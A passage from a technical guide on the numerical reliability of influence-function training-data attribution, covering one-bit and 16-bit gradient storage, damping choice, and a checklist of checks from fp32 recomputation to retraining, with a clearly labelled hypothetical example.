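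Damping may also contribute. Li and colleagues set LoRIF's λ to a tenth of the mean of the r largest eigenvalues, while the LoGra rule uses a tenth of the mean of all of them. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates where the top 256 eigenvalues make up nearly the whole sum, LoRIF's λ would be about 16 times larger. Heo and colleagues wrote their own version of LoRIF and don't report its damping, so it is unclear how much damping contributed.

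A better rule is that one-bit storage is risky when the method later weights directions very unevenly. That later weighting is less uneven if the gradients are rounded after half-whitening, or if the method uses a large λ or a truncated inverse. This rule fits all the cases where the order of operations is known, but the methods also differ in their projections and in what they round. LoRIF, for instance, rounds two factors instead of the gradient matrix. A cleaner test would round the same gradients at different stages. Heo and colleagues came close to this test when they added half-whitening to LoGra and GraSS on OLMo 2, but they measured agreement with EK-FAC, not how one-bit rounding changed the scores.

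### Which gradients the curvature came from

The median correlation of −0.36 over 481 queries suggests a systematic error, because independent random errors would pull the correlations toward zero. One possible source is a mismatch between the stored gradients and the curvature matrix.

LoGra builds its curvature matrix from projected training gradients. If the one-bit version built it from unrounded gradients, the matrix would show very little curvature in the flat directions. Its inverse would then give those directions large weights, even though the rounded gradients contain a lot of error there.

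If the matrix were built from the rounded gradients instead, the rounding error would count as curvature. For normally distributed coordinates of similar size with weak correlations, one-bit rounding adds about 0.36 times the rounded matrix's mean eigenvalue to every direction. This acts as hidden damping, more than three times as large as the usual λ of a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. It would suppress the error in flat directions, but it would also move the ranking toward the one given by the plain inner product.

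Heo and colleagues don't say whether they fitted the curvature for the one-bit versions to rounded or unrounded gradients. The collapse in LoGra's one-bit scores looks more like the result of using unrounded gradients, since rounded ones would have added heavy damping, which should have prevented the worst of it. If so, refitting the curvature to the rounded gradients might recover some of the scores, but with more damping than the user chose.

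### From 32 bits to 16

All these comparisons of stored gradients start from 16 bits. QLESS uses 16-bit LESS as its baseline, and the correlations on GPT-2 are between fp16 and one-bit scores. The sizes that Li and colleagues report for LoGra also work out to two bytes per number. The experiments therefore measure the effect of going from 16 bits to one, but not from 32 bits to 16. Quirke and colleagues mention lower precision as a way to reduce the resources needed to collect gradients, but warn that its effect on accuracy "has not been well-characterized".

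The one-bit failures allow a rough estimate of how 16-bit storage would affect the scores. LoGra with a random projection had a correlation of 0.09 at 96 KB. If the rounding errors acted like independent noise, that noise was about 12 times as large as the variation in the scores. The largest bf16 rounding error is about 150 times smaller than the one-bit error, so the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.997 for bf16 and more than 0.9999 for fp16. These figures could be too optimistic, because the negative values in the table show that the errors aren't always independent. They still suggest that rounding a finished gradient to 16 bits does little damage, even in a method that fails with one-bit rounding, though it can swap the order of examples with nearly equal scores.

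That estimate leaves out underflow in fp16. Half-whitening also helps with underflow, because it rescales most of the coordinates that EOGP keeps so that their typical size is near 1, far above fp16's lower limit. Raw gradients stored without this rescaling don't have that protection.

It also leaves out errors from computing the gradient, such as those Lee found in bf16. Comparing a 16-bit store with a one-bit store can't reveal these errors if both start from the same faulty gradients.

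## What to check before trusting attribution scores

The checks below run from the fastest, which takes seconds, to the slowest, which can take hundreds of training runs. The order matters because a damping sweep on corrupted gradients mostly measures how λ affects the corruption. Most need only a sample. Heo and colleagues used 1,000 training examples and 100 queries to compare compression methods on OLMo 2, and ten queries are enough to find serious problems.

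### 1. Count non-finite scores and zeroed gradients

The first check is to count the scores that are infinite or undefined. Even one means that a number overflowed, a solver diverged or the code divided by zero. Sorting code often puts undefined values at one end of the list without a warning, so they can turn up among the top examples. The fix is to lower the solver's step size or move the stage that overflowed to fp32. Clipping the values only hides the problem. In one long run, clipping made all of MAGIC's scores finite, but they still barely predicted the results of retraining.

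The next check is to count the gradient entries that are exactly zero in each layer. Some zeros are correct, such as those for the embedding of a word that doesn't appear in the document. The worrying ones are zero in fp16 but not in fp32. More than a few of these are a reason to use loss scaling or switch to bf16.

Entire gradients can also be close to zero when the model already predicts an example well. If the code computes probabilities in bf16, a probability of 0.999 rounds to 1, and the error signal for the correct token disappears. Bergson's optional label smoothing keeps these gradients away from zero by setting the target probability slightly below 1. However, the scores are then based on a different loss from the one used in training, so computing the probabilities in fp32 is a better first step.

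### 2. Score the same example alone and in a batch

To process several documents in one batch, a program usually pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. The model ignores the filler, so in exact arithmetic a document's gradient doesn't depend on the rest of its batch. If the computed gradient changes with the batch, the document's score depends partly on which other documents were in it.

Bergson's diagnostic command, `test_model_configuration`, checks for this problem both with padding and in batches of equal-length documents, which helps to identify the source. According to the documentation, the disagreement comes from PyTorch's optimized attention kernels, the low-level routines that compute attention quickly. The command tries settings that take progressively more compute and reports which ones the model needs. The first is PyTorch's plain attention kernel, followed by fp32 with TF32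 matrix multiplication and then full fp32, both also with the plain kernel. The command also detects chat templates that insert the start or end marker twice, a mistake that extra precision wouldn't fix.

Users of other libraries can do a similar test by hand. They can take a few documents of different lengths and compute each one's gradient alone, in a batch with documents of the same length, and in a batch with longer documents, which adds padding. They can then compare each document's three gradients layer by layer using cosine similarity. If only the padded version differs, grouping documents of similar length should help.

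Not all models need the more expensive settings. Bergson's developers measured how long it took to collect gradients for 500 documents on one A100:

| Settings | Pythia-160M | Change | OLMo-2-1B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 31.2 s | | 45.5 s | |
| bf16, plain attention | 31.0 s | −0.7% | 53.9 s | +18.4% |
| fp32 with TF32 | 26.6 s | −14.7% | 51.3 s | +12.7% |
| fp32 with TF32, plain attention | 27.5 s | −11.9% | 54.0 s | +18.8% |
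| Full fp32 | 35.4 s | +13.3% | 131.8 s | +189.8% |
| Full fp32, plain attention | 40.6 s | +29.9% | 141.2 s | +210.5% |

If time scaled linearly with the number of documents, a million documents on OLMo-2-1B would take about 25 hours in bf16, 29 in fp32 with TF32 and 73 in full fp32. The slowdown from full fp32 seems to grow with model size. An earlier version of Bergson's documentation gives 105.5 seconds in bf16 and 569.2 in full fp32 for OLMo-2-7B, more than five times as long.

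Passing this check shows only that the gradients are consistent. A document could have the same wrong gradient alone and in every batch.

### 3. Recompute a sample in fp32

The next check is to recompute the gradients for a sample of queries and training examples in full fp32, with TF32 off, and compare the new scores with the original ones. Keeping λ and the curvature matrix fixed ensures that any difference comes from the gradients. At the speed in the table, this takes less than five minutes for 1,000 documents on OLMo-2-1B.

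A random sample from a large dataset would contain almost none of the top examples, so for ten queries, one could take the top 20 examples for each and add 800 at random. The random examples help catch important examples that low precision has pushed far down the list. The sample should also include some of the longest documents, since Lee found much larger bf16 errors on long prompts than on short ones.

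Rank correlation and the overlap between the two top 20s are both needed, because rank correlation mostly reflects the middle of the list and can be high even if many of the top examples have changed. Heo and colleagues also use NDCG@20, a version of top-20 overlap that gives more weight to higher positions. Under their definition, a wrong example in first place lowers the score by 14% of the maximum and one in 20th place lowers it by 3%, while reordering the correct 20 doesn't change the score.

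Overlap between lists of top-scoring examples needs a baseline, because examples with large gradients can score highly for almost any query. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, found a similar effect when studying which output tokens respond most as a language model's weights move in a given direction. Different estimates of the same direction shared 82% to 99% of their top 20 tokens, but random directions shared 35% to 49%. For influence scores, a simple baseline is the overlap between the top 20 examples for two unrelated queries.

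If the overlap is low, the gaps between scores can help explain why. When the examples ranked 15th to 40th have nearly equal scores, small rounding errors will reorder them, so a longer list without exact positions is better. If examples with clearly higher scores drop out, the low-precision gradients are wrong and at least part of the calculation should move to fp32.

### Which stages to keep in fp32

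Bergson collects gradients in fp32 by default, with TF32 off, and converts the query and training gradients to fp32 before scoring them. Users who don't have enough memory or compute to use fp32 everywhere should start with the stages where it adds the least overhead.

The final products and the scores should always be in fp32. The program can convert gradients stored in 16-bit precision to fp32 just before multiplying them, so the gradients take no extra disk space.

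The curvature matrix needs at least fp32 for its long sums and its inversion. People usually estimate the matrix from a sample (Heo and colleagues used 10,000 conversations for OLMo 2), so the extra computation for higher precision doesn't grow with the dataset. NVIDIA's *Source code for emerging_optimizers.utils.eig*, part of a library of training optimizers, retries an eigendecomposition in 64 bits if the first attempt fails. The retry won't catch small eigenvalues that are finite but wrong, so it is safer to use 64 bits from the start if there is time. For solvers that use Hessian-vector products, Sweeney computes the products in fp32 even when the model is in bf16.

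Query gradients are also worth computing in fp32, since there are few of them and an error in one affects every score for that query.

Training gradients take the most compute. For these, fp32 with TF32 is a good compromise, since it added only 13% to the time for OLMo-2-1B. However, TF32 is only as precise as fp16, so a model as sensitive to rounding as the one Lee tested may need full fp32. You can usually store the finished gradients in 16 bits, as long as they don't underflow.

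### 4. Sweep the damping

The next step is to recompute the sample's scores with λ increasing tenfold at a time from a thousandth of the default to a thousand times the default, and also with the plain inner product, which gives the ranking for very large λ. With EK-FAC, the sweep takes little extra compute because changing λ changes only the denominators.

It's best to do this before building a gradient store, because a store like EOGP's has λ built into its rounded coordinates and can't supply exact scores for a different λ.

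Stopping an iterative solver early adds hidden damping, which can make the sweep look stable. In the sensitivity study by Wang, Deng and colleagues, the default LiSSA settings (a step size of 1/5 and 1,000 steps) add hidden damping of about 0.005, five times the default λ. Smaller values of λ therefore need more steps, enough that adding further steps no longer changes the scores.

The scores fail this check if many of the top examples change when λ moves by a factor of ten or less. In that case, the options are to report only the examples that persist or to find better evidence for a particular λ. If the ranking at the default λ is almost the same as the ranking from the plain inner product, the curvature matrix has little effect on the ranking, and a method without one would give similar results with much less compute.

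### A hypothetical run

Suppose someone wants to know which training documents led a 1-billion-parameter model to give a certain answer. They collected gradients in bf16 and set λ to 0.1 times each layer's mean eigenvalue. All the numbers in this example are invented. They first recompute a sample of 1,000 documents in full fp32:

| Comparison (invented numbers) | Rank correlation | Top 20 in common |
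|---|---|---|
| bf16 and full fp32 | 0.97 | 11 |
| fp32 with TF32 and full fp32 | 0.999 | 19 |
| Two unrelated queries, both in full fp32 | 0.30 | 5 |

A high rank correlation can hide large changes among the top-ranked documents. With bf16, the rank correlation was 0.97, but only 11 of the top 20 documents stayed in the top 20, and even unrelated queries share five. Near-ties don't explain the change, because several of the lost documents had scored clearly above lower-ranked ones. TF32 fixes nearly all of the problem, so the researchers collect the gradients again with that setting.

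They then sweep the multiple of the mean eigenvalue, using the full fp32 gradients for the sample. The last column repeats the precision comparison at each value:

| Multiple (invented numbers) | Top 20 in common with the default | Top 20 in common between bf16 and fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.1 (default) | 20 | 11 |
| 1 | 17 | 15 |
| 10 | 12 | 18 |
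| 100 | 9 | 19 |

Suppose 13 documents are in the top 20 when the damping value λ is 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Their presence there doesn't depend much on the choice of λ within that hundredfold range, while that of the other seven does. At λ = 0.0001, the results overlap with those at the default λ no more than results for unrelated queries overlap with each other.

The last column shows why it's a bad idea to choose λ by how well two number formats agree. At a multiple of 100, bf16 is almost as good as fp32, but the ranking shares only nine of its top 20 with the default. Heavy damping has reduced the rounding errors but also removed most of the effect of curvature.

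Even the 13 stable documents might not be the ones that mattered. Ranking documents by length would pass both checks, because a document's length doesn't change with the number format or λ. The checks can find scores that depend on arbitrary choices, but they can't show that stable scores are right.

### 5. Choose λ with the indicator ξ

Wang, Deng and colleagues derived the indicator ξ, which requires no retraining, to help find a λ with a high LDS. You can average ξ over the queries for each λ in a fine grid, plot the curve and choose the λ where the average is closest to 0.5. If the scores use projected gradients, ξ must also use the projected query gradients and the projected curvature matrix.

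Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well as 0.5 in the published tests, so it is worth comparing the top 20 at all three. An example that makes the list at only one threshold doesn't have a well-established place in it.

If the curve never reaches 0.5 or crosses it more than once, the rule doesn't identify a clear choice of λ. The chosen λ could also fall outside the range where the top examples stayed at the top. In the hypothetical run, a multiple of 0.03 would support the default, while a multiple of 10 would contradict it. Only retraining could show which ranking was better.

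The theory behind ξ also assumes one λ for the whole model, while EK-FAC usually has a separate λ for each layer. One could vary the multiple of the mean eigenvalue and compute ξ using each layer's own λ, but the published tests don't cover this. Even a λ with a good ξ can give inaccurate scores, because ξ helps to choose between values of λ but doesn't measure how well the scores predict retraining.

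### 6. Retrain

Retraining is the only check here that compares the scores with the actual effects of removing data. The standard version computes LDS from models trained on random subsets. Repeatedly resampling the retrained models gives a confidence interval, which should be reported with the LDS. Using 400 retrained models, Quirke and colleagues found an LDS of 0.26 for EK-FAC, with a 95% interval of ±0.015. With 100 models, the interval would be about twice as wide. An LDS difference of 0.02 between two values of λ might then be hard to distinguish from noise, although some of the noise cancels when both use the same retrained models.

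A removal test can take fewer runs. Heo and colleagues removed between 50 and 300 of the highest-scoring examples, retrained GPT-2 five times for each number removed, and compared the rise in perplexity with the rise after removing random examples. Quirke and colleagues ran a smaller removal test of MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the 10% of training tokens with the highest scores raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The comparison with random removal is essential because removing any data can change the loss.

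Removal tests only show whether the top group matters as a whole, and unlike LDS, they need new training runs for each ranking. If the effects are small, the retrained models' losses should also be measured in fp32. In Sweeney's experiments, the noise in loss differences was about 2 × 10⁻⁵ in fp32 and 10⁻⁴ in bf16.

If the interval for LDS includes zero, or removing the top-scoring examples has no more effect than removing random ones, there is little reason to use the scores. A better curvature estimate might help. Quirke and colleagues suggest differentiating through training when the exact order of the examples matters, but this requires access to the training run.

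If a model is too large to retrain, the next best option is to test the same method on a smaller model from the same family, trained on similar data. A damping value expressed as a multiple of the mean eigenvalue is more likely to carry over than λ itself, because curvature differs between models. This test is still weaker evidence than retraining the large model, since Wang, Deng and colleagues found that the best settings varied between models and datasets.

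Another option is to measure agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC on the large model. On GPT-2, this agreement correlated with LDS at 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the measure, but 25 of the 28 configurations that Heo and colleagues tested were compressed methods at different storage budgets. The result therefore gives little support for using agreement with EK-FAC to choose λ. The EK-FAC scores are also computed with a particular λ, so using a different one would lower the agreement even if it improved LDS.

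Bergson also has a retrieval test for large models. It uses synthetic facts and measures how highly the scores rank the training documents that logically imply the answer to a query. A very poor result is a warning sign, but a good result is less informative because a document can imply an answer without being the reason the model gives that answer.

### What a paper should report

Knowing only that "λ = 0.01" isn't enough to reproduce a ranking. KFAC-JAX's *Standard API*, the documentation for a library of K-FAC optimizers, advises scaling the damping with the loss. Readers therefore also need to know whether the loss was summed or averaged over tokens, and whether the curvature was summed or averaged over examples. Bergson sums the loss over tokens by default. Switching to an average divides each document's gradient by its length, so changing λ can't fully compensate when lengths vary.

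The paper should also name the curvature matrix and state whether λ is the same for every layer. If the paper uses an iterative solver, it should give the step size and number of steps.

A paper that reports attribution scores should list the number formats used for the forward and backward passes, the stored gradients, the curvature matrix, the inversion and the final scores. It should also state whether TF32 was on and which attention kernel the model used. Bergson saves each command's settings with its results, so publishing those files would provide much of this information.

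Finally, the paper should report the range of λ in the damping sweep and how many of the top examples stayed at the top. For the hypothetical run, two sentences would cover most of what to report: "We set λ to 0.1 times each layer's mean EK-FAC eigenvalue, with losses summed over tokens and curvature averaged over 10,000 documents. We collected gradients in fp32 with TF32, stored them in bf16 and did everything else in fp32; 13 of the top 20 documents stayed in the top 20 when we divided or multiplied λ by 10."
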